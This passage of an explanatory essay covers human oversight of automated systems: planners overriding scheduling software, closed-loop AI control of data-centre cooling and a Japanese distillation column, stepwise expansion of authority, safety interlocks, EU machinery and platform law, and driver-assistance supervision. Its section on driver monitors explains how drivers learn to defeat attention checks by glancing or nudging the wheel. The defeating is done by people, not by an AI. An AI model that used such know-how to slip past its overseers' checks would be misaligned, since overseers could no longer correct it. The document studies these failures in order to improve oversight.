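She would probably change her behaviour long before that. Once her confidence is low enough, she starts testing the batches that she herself suspects, including some that the software hasn't flagged. This is a fairer comparison, so she comes to trust the software again. She goes back to following it, false alarms lower her confidence again, and the cycle repeats.

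De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better than the person but few cases need action (less than about 23% with the figures above), her belief about which is better never settles. If the machine is worse and many cases need action (more than about 58%), she may become permanently convinced that it is better. So frequent overriding doesn't have to come from a prejudice against machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) also points out.

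The result depends on the supervisor ignoring the cases she doesn't check. If she knew each version's error rate, she could tell the versions apart by counting flags, since the good version would raise about 180 per 1,000 batches and the bad one about 330. Real supervisors rarely know these rates in advance, but the example shows that untested batches contain some information.

The proofs also suggest a remedy, because the person's belief converges on the truth if she acts only on her own judgment and merely notes the machine's advice. A plant could run new software this way for a trial period, though its planners would ignore some good advice in the meantime.

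### Judging a planner by her overrides

A manager can't tell whether a planner overrides too often from her override rate or acceptance rate alone. The share of her overrides that improved the schedule is a little better but can still mislead. If nine overrides each lose an hour and the tenth saves 20 hours, 90% of them were mistakes, but the plant is still 11 hours ahead. Neither the share nor the net hours saved includes the bad drafts she accepted.

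The plant can recover some of the missing evidence by simulating the rejected schedule using that week's actual events. In the syrup example, the rejected draft would have been 13 hours late and the planner's schedule was four hours late, so her override saved nine hours. If the caps had arrived at 6 a.m., her override would have added four hours of delay. The plant should also simulate alternatives to accepted drafts, or a planner who never changes anything will have no recorded mistakes. The simulation becomes unreliable where the order of jobs affects how people work, for instance if a crew running late cleans more hastily.

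An experiment avoids this problem by trying both options. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments to measure the effect of managers' interventions at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms set most prices. Testing a single planner's changes is much harder. Suppose her changes reduce lateness by two hours a week on average, but lateness varies from week to week with a standard deviation of eight hours. If the plant chose between her schedule and the software's at random each week, it would need about 500 weeks, or nearly ten years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

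Checking her reasons is quicker. She can record why she overrides a draft, and the plant can later find out whether the caps were really late. Over a year, it might learn that overrides for missing materials are nearly always justified and that those for expected rush orders rarely are. The plant would then know which facts to add to the software's data. Checking reasons would also be fairer to the planner, who may have had good grounds for a change that turned out badly.

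### What the planner owes the people on the schedule

In the syrup example, the software and the planner both put mint last. The line stops at 11 p.m., and someone then has to clean it until 2 a.m. The software didn't count this cleaning time because no job came after it. A cleaner who has worked three late nights in a row may want to know why.

"The computer chose it" is a poor answer from a planner who could have changed the schedule. She should be able to say what the software was trying to minimise, what information about the cleaner it used, how an alternative would have compared, and who can still change the shift. Here she could answer that running mint first would have made the deliveries ten hours late in total instead of four, and that nobody had checked who worked late last week. Admitting the missed check is embarrassing, but it gives the cleaner something to object to. For a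 larger schedule, the planner could run the software again with the cleaner on the day shift and compare the results.

Managers also need acceptable reasons for their overrides. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* quotes one who asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavy man was better at a task than a small 67-year-old woman. The software may well lack such information, but a manager who assigns work by age and build could be breaking discrimination law. The manager should at least consider whether he would be willing to tell the woman his reason directly.

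The EU's Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, turns some of these duties into law for platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform must tell workers that it uses automated systems to make or support decisions such as who gets which task, and must disclose the main parameters. Workers can ask for an explanation of such a decision, and the platform must give them a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give its reasons in writing. Workers can ask for a review of these decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

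The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems and give them the authority to override automated decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. At least every two years, it must evaluate how the systems affect workers and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation.

The directive does not cover ordinary factory staff, or warehouse managers like Amazon's. The EU's data protection rules give employees some rights against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but those rights usually would not apply to a schedule that a planner has genuinely reviewed. Other protection depends on where they work. In Germany, a works council elected by the staff has a say in when the working day starts and ends. California requires large warehouses to give workers a written description of their quotas, and *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged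 Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law* (Smith, 2024) reports that the state fined Amazon over two sites. That law covers how fast people must work, so it would not help the cleaner find out why she is on the late shift again.

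## Manufacturing: from advice to closed-loop control

A planner can often correct a bad schedule the next day, but a machine operator may have only minutes to correct a bad setting, and may have to choose hundreds of settings a day. Some companies have therefore stopped asking people to approve each one. At Google's data centres and at a Japanese chemical plant, people first carried out the AI's recommendations themselves, and the software later began applying them directly.

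### Cooling Google's data centres

Data centres cool their servers with the same kinds of pumps, chillers and cooling towers that many factories use. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes software that Google and its AI company DeepMind trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some of its neural networks predicted how efficiently the building would run under different settings. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could avoid settings that would break a limit. Google tested it at a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off, and reported that cooling took 40% less energy with them on.

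The saving is smaller as a share of the electricity bill. Evans and Gao put it at 15% of the site's overhead, the energy that doesn't go to the computers. If the computers use 100 units and everything else uses 20, the overhead falls to 17 and the whole bill falls by 2.5%.

At that stage managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google began letting the software apply its settings directly in 2017 and announced the change in August 2018. Gamble and Gao explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that operators had learned from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling over more machines, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The new system reads the sensors and chooses settings every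 five minutes, the same interval as in the imagined reactor.

Direct control saved about 30% on average, less than the 40% reported for the advisory version. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 30% figure measures energy per unit of cooling against a historical baseline. But Gamble and Gao also say they deliberately kept the software within a narrower range of conditions, giving up some savings for safety. Closing the loop could be worthwhile without producing better settings, as long as it applied good ones without anyone's labour.

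The improvement grew from 12% to about 30% in the first nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to the growing amount of training data. They report no comparison with a site that ran without the AI over the same months, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed.

They list eight safeguards. The software discards any action it has low confidence in and checks the rest against constraints that the operators wrote. It runs on remote servers, so the local control system checks its instructions again against its own constraints. Other safeguards keep the remote software and the local system in constant communication and monitor for constraint violations. If the AI violates a constraint, control transfers smoothly to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. Rule-based control remains as a backup, and operators can switch the AI off at any time.

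All these savings are Google's own figures. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% in later experiments at two buildings, which DeepMind and Google ran with the building-management company Trane. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions earn the highest score, often by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an outside appraisal of the work, describes the sites as a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. It treats the results as two live experiments, not as evidence of a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public source showing that the controller worked that way. A company considering such a system would do better to expect savings near 10% than 40%,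 although the developers measured the lower figures too.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one column extracts butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance quickly, and the plant's existing controllers couldn't compensate, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

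The control-systems company Yokogawa and the plant's owner at the time, JSR, gave this job to a reinforcement-learning program. It moves the valves itself, whereas the AI in the imagined reactor only chooses a target temperature. Yokogawa (2022) says the program first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then compared its choices with past records, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and with live data. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. During this stage, operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story. After these checks, the companies closed the loop for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and its emergency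 shutdown, and it had a plan for an AI malfunction.

One member of the plant's team recalls that operators rang him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. His colleagues stress that the operators could simply stop it and return to normal control. But operators who think they need permission may wait too long, so a plant that relies on a stop button should tell the night shift that nobody will blame them for pressing it.

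Yokogawa (2023) reported that the new owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the system after almost a year of testing. The system had used 40% less steam than manual control, and all its product had met specification. These are the companies' claims, and they compare the AI with earlier manual operation of the column, without a trial that alternated between the two. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But according to the customer story, a new, more stable version began work after the shutdown in early 2022. The two accounts may be describing different shutdowns, but a buyer would need to know whether engineers have to revise the model when the plant changes.

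The AI's long use on the column is better evidence than the percentages, because a manufacturer is unlikely to keep a controller that spoils its product. According to the customer story, the AI still runs the column routinely and keeps the level within 5% of its target.

### Why companies stop asking for approval

Google's stated reason was the work involved. Will Dutton of UiPath, which sells automation software, makes a similar point in Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*. He writes that people who no longer enter data may end up supervising a growing volume of machine output instead. The law firm Foley & Lardner argues in *Five Steps Every Manufacturer and Supply Chain Manager Should Take* (2026) that approving each decision would cancel out the efficiency gains in high-volume, time-critical operations.

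Response time matters less in these two cases than one might expect. Five minutes is enough time to press an accept button. At Yokkaichi, coordination was as much of a difficulty as speed, since the plant's staff say that a human can't operate two valves at once. A plant can find out whether typing is the problem by adding an accept button first. If operators still can't keep up, they have too many decisions to think about, and approving them faster would only mean thinking less about each one.

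Labour is expensive and, in some industries, scarce. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Masataka Masutani, JSR's general manager of production technology, spoke of an ageing workforce and a lack of people to replace it. Yokogawa says the AI removed the need for highly experienced operators to control the valves manually day and night, but doesn't say whether the plant now employs fewer people. If someone still has to watch the screen, the work takes less effort, but the company still has to staff the post.

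A good record in advisory mode adds to the pressure to drop human approval, since approving a correct proposal looks like wasted time. Rich Campagna of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Manufacturing Today that most customers at first only let its agents recommend network policies. After seeing enough sound recommendations, they may drop approval for one class of decisions and keep it for others.

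There is less evidence for competition. JSR spoke of enhancing competitiveness in its announcement, and companies probably watch what their rivals automate, but the available surveys mostly cover plans and opinions. In Yokogawa's own 2021 survey of 534 decision-makers at 390 manufacturers, 42% expected AI process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years. Foley cites a 2026 PwC survey in which only 37% of operations leaders were comfortable letting AI agents carry out whole processes.

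Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, cites Deloitte for a wider gap: about three-quarters of manufacturers intend to deploy AI agents within two years, but only one in five has a model reliable enough to run unsupervised. Later he writes that about 20% of organisations have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. The two figures may come from the same finding, but mature governance isn't the same as a reliable model. PwC and Deloitte both sell advice on AI, Panigrahi is an executive at a company that sells software to manufacturers, and neither article gives a sample size. None of these surveys measures how many control loops manufacturers have closed.

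### Widening the software's authority in steps

Most people who sell or build these systems recommend giving them authority gradually. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The interviews were about AI in software engineering, not factories, but some of the practitioners build autonomous machines. A consultant on underwater vehicles said his customers imagined an operator pressing one button and the vehicle completing its mission. He broke that vision into about 250 parts and tested each, because in his experience people come to trust a system as they see it work step by step.

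The reasoning behind this approach is that software that has done well with its current authority will probably do well with slightly more, and if it doesn't, the company can return to the previous level. Enough of these small increases take a plant from typed recommendations to a reactor that runs unattended, without anyone having to trust the software with much more authority all at once.

The record from one step is a good argument for taking the next when it is relevant to that next step. The January test at Yokkaichi couldn't show how the AI would behave in summer. The companies kept testing for most of a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40 degrees Celsius, before formally adopting the system.

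The consultant also described engineers who extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled trials. In a later test the vehicle, worth $5 million, went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. This is one man's recollection, but the mistake is easy to recognise. The engineers treated the old version's good record as evidence that the new version was reliable.

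### When a good record misleads

A record built up while a human corrects errors can make the software look much better than it is. Suppose the reactor model makes 10,000 proposals in advisory mode, of which 50 are bad. The operator rejects 45 of the bad ones, so the production log contains only five bad settings, but without her there would have been 50. To estimate the risk of closing the loop, the plant has to count all the model's proposals, including the rejected ones. It must also work out which rejections were justified, since she will have rejected some good proposals too.

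Her corrections also keep the process in conditions that the model handles well. Suppose the model tends to choose a target 0.2 degrees above the current one. In advisory mode, the operator routinely resets the target to 60 whenever it reaches 60.4. In a closed loop nobody resets it, so the errors accumulate even though each proposal is as good as before. With a new target every five minutes, it climbs from 60 to the approved limit of 63 in 75 minutes.

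The record may also come from narrower conditions than the approval covers. Operators who ran the reactor by hand for ten years may have almost always kept it between 59 and 61 degrees and made only a handful of batches at 63. The quality unit approves 58 to 63 because all those batches were fine. But software that looks for the fastest reaction may hold the reactor at 63. Nearly all new production would then be within the approved range but at a temperature where the plant has little experience.

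Some harm appears too late to enter a system's record. In the imagined plant, pharmacies reported the cloudy bottles after four months, so a three-month trial of the same reactor could have ended with a perfect record before the first complaints arrived. Bosch and colleagues similarly observe that trusting a system because of its results works for organisations when feedback is quick, but works badly when failures are silent or a single failure is catastrophic.

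Most trials are also too short to provide much evidence about rare failures. One member of the Yokkaichi team rates the AI's reliability at 100%. If failures occur at random, 35 days without one are consistent, at the 95% level, with an average of one failure every 12 days. A year without one is consistent with an average of one every four months. Such a rate may be acceptable if a failure means some wasted steam and a quick return to manual control, but not if it means an explosion.

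Returning to manual control becomes harder with each stage of automation. In the first month of closed-loop control, the operators can take over at once because they did the job by hand the month before. After five years, some of them have retired, and their replacements have never done it. The plant should test the fallback at every stage, for example by running the column manually for a day, and treat a bad result as a reason not to automate further.

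Despite these problems, gradual release is better than switching everything over at once. Manufacturing Today recommends that plants extend the system's authority one class of decisions at a time and reduce it automatically when data quality, production conditions or the model's behaviour change. The automatic reductions are easier to neglect because they don't save any labour.

### Approving limits instead of actions

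In closed-loop control, people approve the operating limits instead of each action. Who approves them depends on the industry. In the imagined medicine plant, the quality unit approves the reactor's range. Under the international guideline ICH Q8, a company can also propose a "design space" for the regulator to approve. This is a tested combination of material properties and process conditions that gives good quality. Moving within that space doesn't count as a change, but leaving it normally requires new regulatory approval.

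If a reactor has made good batches at 63 degrees and at high pressure, but never with both together, separate limits on temperature and pressure would still allow the AI to combine them. ICH Q8 warns that a set of separately proven ranges does not amount to a design space. Six settings, each with a highest and a lowest value, give 64 combinations in which every setting is at an extreme, and the plant has probably run at few of them. People rarely explore these combinations, but an optimiser may well select them because they appear profitable.

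US federal process-safety rules require plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to have written safe upper and lower operating limits and a written procedure for managing changes. The procedure must cover the technical reason for a change, its effect on safety and who authorises it. The rules exempt a "replacement in kind" from this procedure, such as a new pump that meets the old pump's specification. A retrained model should not qualify, even if a supplier argues that its inputs, outputs and limits are unchanged, because unlike the new pump, it may behave differently from the one it replaces.

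A sensible approval would therefore list the changes that end it. Besides wider limits, these would include a retrained model, a new sensor, an ingredient from a new supplier (as in the case of the eleven patients) and a different objective. A change of objective is the easiest to overlook. If managers set the software to save steam instead of time, every limit stays the same, but the reactor may run mostly at the opposite end of the range.

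### Safety systems outside the AI

Limits in software don't help if the software fails to apply them or reads a faulty sensor. Process plants therefore have separate equipment, called a safety instrumented system, that shuts down the process when it crosses a dangerous limit. In the reactor, this might be a second thermometer, a simple logic unit and a valve that cuts off the steam at 80 degrees. The international standard IEC 61511, which governs such systems in the process industries, calls for enough separation from the ordinary controls that a fault in those controls can't disable the protection.

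The standard also bars a plant from assuming that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however well it has performed, unless the system meets the standard's requirements for safety equipment. An AI controller would have to run for 34 years without a dangerous failure to demonstrate even that rate with 95% confidence.

If the control system overheats the reactor once every 11 years and the separate shutdown fails one time in 100, a dangerous overheating will get through about once in 1,100 years. This calculation holds only if the two fail independently. If both use the thermometer that reads two degrees low, they will be wrong at the same time. An AI that runs the process closer to its limits can also make dangerous overheating more frequent, even if it never alters the shutdown. If the shutdown has to act three times as often,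 it will fail three times as often. Managers may then want to raise the shutdown temperature to avoid interruptions, but they should treat that as a change to the safety system, not as routine tuning.

A telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues applies the same principle to software, arguing that one AI system shouldn't write both a program and the guardrails that check it, just as developers shouldn't be the only people to test their own work. A shutdown valve is a stronger check than a second AI because engineers can predict everything the valve will do.

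But the valve protects only against the hazards engineers designed it for. It would stop the reactor from bursting at 80 degrees but not prevent a by-product from forming at 62.5.

### Proceed, pause and escalate

Panigrahi proposes sorting an AI agent's actions into three zones, which leave room for human judgment between ordinary operation and an emergency shutdown. In the *proceed* zone, the agent carries out low-risk actions of a kind it has often completed successfully. In the *pause* zone, for moderate risk or novelty, it waits briefly for confirmation. In the *escalate* zone, a person reviews the case before anything happens on the shop floor.

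For the reactor, the software might proceed with changes of up to half a degree between 59 and 61, pause for anything else within the approved range, and escalate if a change would go outside that range or an ingredient is unfamiliar. An automatic stop would remain as a backup. If 95% of the 288 daily proposals go ahead, 4% pause for two minutes of attention and 1% need a 15-minute review, the operators spend about 66 minutes a day on them, instead of the 48 hours needed to review every proposal carefully.

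Foley's scheme has no such middle ground. In its advisory tier, the AI recommends and people decide. In its semi-autonomous tier, the AI recommends and people approve. In the third tier, the AI acts without human intervention. The first two tiers are both assistive use, so a company that followed the scheme literally would stop approving decisions all at once when it moved to the third.

A pause needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. If the software goes ahead after two minutes without a response, the pause zone has the same weakness as the self-publishing schedule, and at three in the morning it may be no check at all. Treating silence as a refusal reduces efficiency somewhat, but this usually does less harm than acting without approval.

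Zones also depend on the software detecting that a case is unusual. With the eleven patients, a model that checked only the ingredient's specification and the temperature limits would have paused at most for a routine confirmation. The supplier's name would have been a better trigger than the model's confidence. Panigrahi suggests checking whether the cases the system marks as uncertain are the ones that later need correction. A plant should also check some of the cases marked as confident.

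He also recommends tracking how often the system escalates and how long people take to resolve each case, which would show whether they have gone back to approving by reflex.

### Who answers for the limits

One objection to this arrangement is that it moves accountability to people far from the plant. An engineer at headquarters may sign off the limits in March, and a supplier in another country may train the model. When the temperature rises one night in November, neither of them can see the reactor, and the operator watching it had no part in their decisions.

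Part of this shift is fair. The operator has lost most of her control over individual settings, so holding her accountable for them would make her a moral crumple zone. The engineer who set the limit at 63 degrees had the time, data and power to choose 61, so he is the right person to question if the limit was reckless.

The objection is stronger when it concerns knowledge. Panigrahi warns that suppliers design for many customers and IT departments for uptime and security, so neither knows what a missed warning costs on a particular line. He wants the operations managers who run the process to set and own the thresholds. Dayan Rodriguez of Microsoft prefers a group that also includes engineers and IT. This brings in more knowledge but makes it easier for each member to assume that somebody else checked the figures. Manufacturing Today proposes one named business owner for each class of decisions,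 which a plant can have alongside such a group.

Having someone sign the limits isn't enough if that person has since left the company. The limits could expire after a year unless someone currently at the plant signs them again after reviewing the past year's alarms and overrides. Whoever signs, the night operator needs the authority to stop the AI without calling anyone.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

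Manufacturers of machines sold in Europe are partly responsible for limits by law. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive. (Some guides still give 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists the corrected dates.) The regulation covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, such as a packaging robot. It would mostly not cover software that chooses a reactor's temperature.

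The regulation's strictest procedure applies to machine learning that protects people. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess six categories of product, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This would include a camera that keeps learning to recognise people and stops a robot when it detects one, but not a model that only learns to pack boxes faster, because that model has no safety function. The regulation reserves this list for products with serious potential risks, for example where standards are missing or methods of assessing the risk are still uncertain.

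Annex III of the regulation requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, record data about safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Approval here takes the form of operating limits, which the manufacturer sets before the sale. The manufacturer must therefore predict how the machine may develop. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the farm machinery trade body CEMA, notes that the risk assessment has to cover the machine's later behaviour.

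Machines that move around by themselves, such as driverless carts, must travel safely within a defined area, using physical borders or obstacle detection. CEMA explains that these machines can have a human supervisor, to whom they must send information and alerts. The supervisor can stop a machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position.

A factory may take on the manufacturer's duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Changes that a machine learns by itself don't count if the manufacturer planned for them. But if the factory's own engineers retrain a robot to work faster, and it then needs a new guard tied into its safety controls, the factory may be treated as the robot's manufacturer.

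The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term includes models that stop learning after development. Manufacturers would clearly benefit if such models were excluded. In a *Joint industry position*, they also asked the European Commission to delay the outside assessment of AI by at least 24 months.

The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed parts of the AI Act, also changed the rules for machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly, and that the Commission must write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards developed under the AI Act.

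European trade unions object to the gap. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* makes their case with an imagined forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, the driver brakes just in time, and no record shows why the system failed. The article claims that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. This is fair for duties such as data governance, but it overlooks the regulation's requirement that self-evolving machines record safety-related decisions. Whether that requirement would help the forklift driver may depend on whether her braking system was still learning when it failed.

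## Driving: from the supervising driver to the remote assistant

The forklift driver in the trade unions' example avoided an accident because she was watching and could brake. Makers of supervised self-steering cars rely on drivers to do the same at motorway speed, where a car travels about 30 metres per second. Level 3 systems let drivers look away until the system prompts them to take over, and a level 4 car may have only an assistant in an office who responds to its requests for guidance.

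| | Supervising driver (level 2) | Driver who takes over on request (level 3) | Remote assistant (level 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The road, but not always what the car has failed to detect | Perhaps a film, until the car asks for help | Images and data from the car, usually after it asks |
| How long they have | Whatever is left once they notice a problem, often a second or two | About ten seconds under the main UN rule | Minutes if the car has stopped safely, almost none if it is moving |
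| What the law expects | To answer for the driving at all times | To stay fit to drive and respond to the request | Most duties fall on the company |

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers on a track in cars that drove themselves almost perfectly but needed supervision. After about 30 minutes, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Despite these reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

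The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because after half an hour of faultless driving they expected the car to deal with it. The 28% shouldn't be read as a crash rate, since people on a test track may also assume that the staff won't let them get hurt, and some drivers would run over a bag on a real road. But the result is a problem for any company that monitors supervision with a camera, because the camera would have rated all 21 drivers as attentive. A batch reviewer who reads every line of a summary but expects it to be right can fail in the same way.

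Two fatal crashes in early 2024 began much like the experiment. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. On a motorway in San Antonio, the car ahead changed lanes abruptly to avoid a stationary Honda, and the Ford hit it at about 75 miles per hour. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the car ahead swerved around two stopped vehicles, and the second Ford hit them at 72 miles per hour. The two crashes killed three people, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

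These drivers were inattentive, unlike the people on the test track. The San Antonio driver kept looking at the car's screen, probably for navigation. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was going about 27 miles per hour over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB found that both had enough opportunity to see the hazard, and it attributed their inaction partly to overreliance on the automation. The cars' automatic braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle at that speed at night, so the driver's attention was the main safeguard.

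### How drivers learn to satisfy the monitor

Ford used a camera to check where drivers were looking, and a timer started when they looked away from the road. But a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If the car allowed five seconds before sounding an alert and half a second of looking ahead reset the count, a driver could spend 91% of her time looking at the screen without hearing the alert. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

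The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitors add up short distractions over a longer period. It also wanted automatic braking, which drivers could switch off, to be on whenever BlueCruise is. BlueCruise could exceed the speed limit by up to 20 miles per hour, and the NTSB wanted tighter limits on this. Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

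Drivers can learn a monitor's timing without meaning to defeat it. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They soon learned how long they had before a warning escalated, and nudged the wheel in time. Fourteen people are too few to tell how common this is, and the car judged attention mainly by force on the wheel, which newer Teslas don't. But drivers still have an incentive to do whatever silences a warning, which may not require watching the road.

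The same institute rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems that year and found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Its sister organisation also found no convincing evidence in insurance data that partial automation, which is sold partly on safety, prevents crashes. This could be because steering assistance prevents some crashes while inattention causes others.

### The federal investigations of Full Self-Driving

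Tesla sells a more capable level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, has several investigations into Tesla's systems. The agency usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, which looks for a possible defect. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that if the problem may be real and significant, an engineering analysis follows, which can end in a recall or no finding.

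| Investigation | Vehicles covered (estimate) | Incidents when NHTSA opened this stage | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, 1 of them fatal, and 6 further incidents to analyse | Engineering analysis, opened March 2026 |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | 2,882,566 | 58, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation, opened October 2025 |
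| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | 1,000 | 4, with no crashes | Petition, opened October 2026 |

FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. Tesla added software that is meant to detect when glare, dust or fog is obscuring the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which this software missed common visibility problems or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Drivers who notice glare still can't tell whether it is affecting how well FSD drives. After several trips into low sun that went well, a driver has little reason to take over on the next one.

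Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is now examining whether the updated version has the same fault. Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million cars would not give a reliable crash rate, because the 3.2 million are cars that might have the defect, and there may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla said that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

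In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA investigates cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes, and asks whether the system's unexpected moves "forestall the driver's supervision". Some cars appear to have stopped correctly at a red light and then driven into the intersection. Others changed into an opposing lane with little notice. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 45 miles per hour, close the gap by 40 metres every second, so a driver whose car suddenly crosses the centre line may react too late even if she was watching carefully.

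The law still treats the person supervising the car as its driver. Tesla describes FSD as a level 2 system, so NHTSA considers the driver fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic laws. If the car moves off at a red light faster than a competent driver could reach the brake, the driver is in a moral crumple zone, held responsible for an error she could not have prevented. The competent-reviewer standard proposed for signers would excuse her, but not a driver who was reading messages.

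### How Tesla relaxed supervision

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Tesla carried out the recall without agreeing with NHTSA's analysis. Four months later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update worked, because some cars that had received it had crashed, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

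Since 2024, Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes, which should measure attention better than a force sensor. Drivers who look ahead can go longer without touching the wheel. According to Tesla's manual, as reported by Digital Trends, the visual monitoring won't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses in bright sun, and glare is one of the conditions in which FSD most needs a watchful driver.

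An update in 2024 also changed the warning that FSD was "degraded" from red to yellow and removed its chime. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla to explain the change and to provide any tests of how it affected drivers. A driver looking at her phone is more likely to notice a chime than a yellow symbol, though Tesla may have had a reason for the change, such as too many false alarms.

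The letter also asked Tesla to list where drivers may put their hands and what else they may do while FSD drives. NHTSA had collected public statements that seem more permissive than a manual would be. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning the seat back. When someone asked him in December 2025 about texting while using FSD, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine poor-visibility crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing the system or that they had to intervene. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

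On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash is not yet evidence about the software or its monitor.

### A driver who overrode the car

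Human intervention can also be dangerous. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house at more than 70 miles per hour, killing a woman inside. The street's speed limit was 30. The driver had switched on FSD, but NTSB investigators found from the car's data that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100% (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, preliminary report, 2026).

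The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* observes that this supports Tesla's account that the driver caused the crash. But the data don't show why he pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, lost consciousness or misunderstood what the car would still do while he pressed it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

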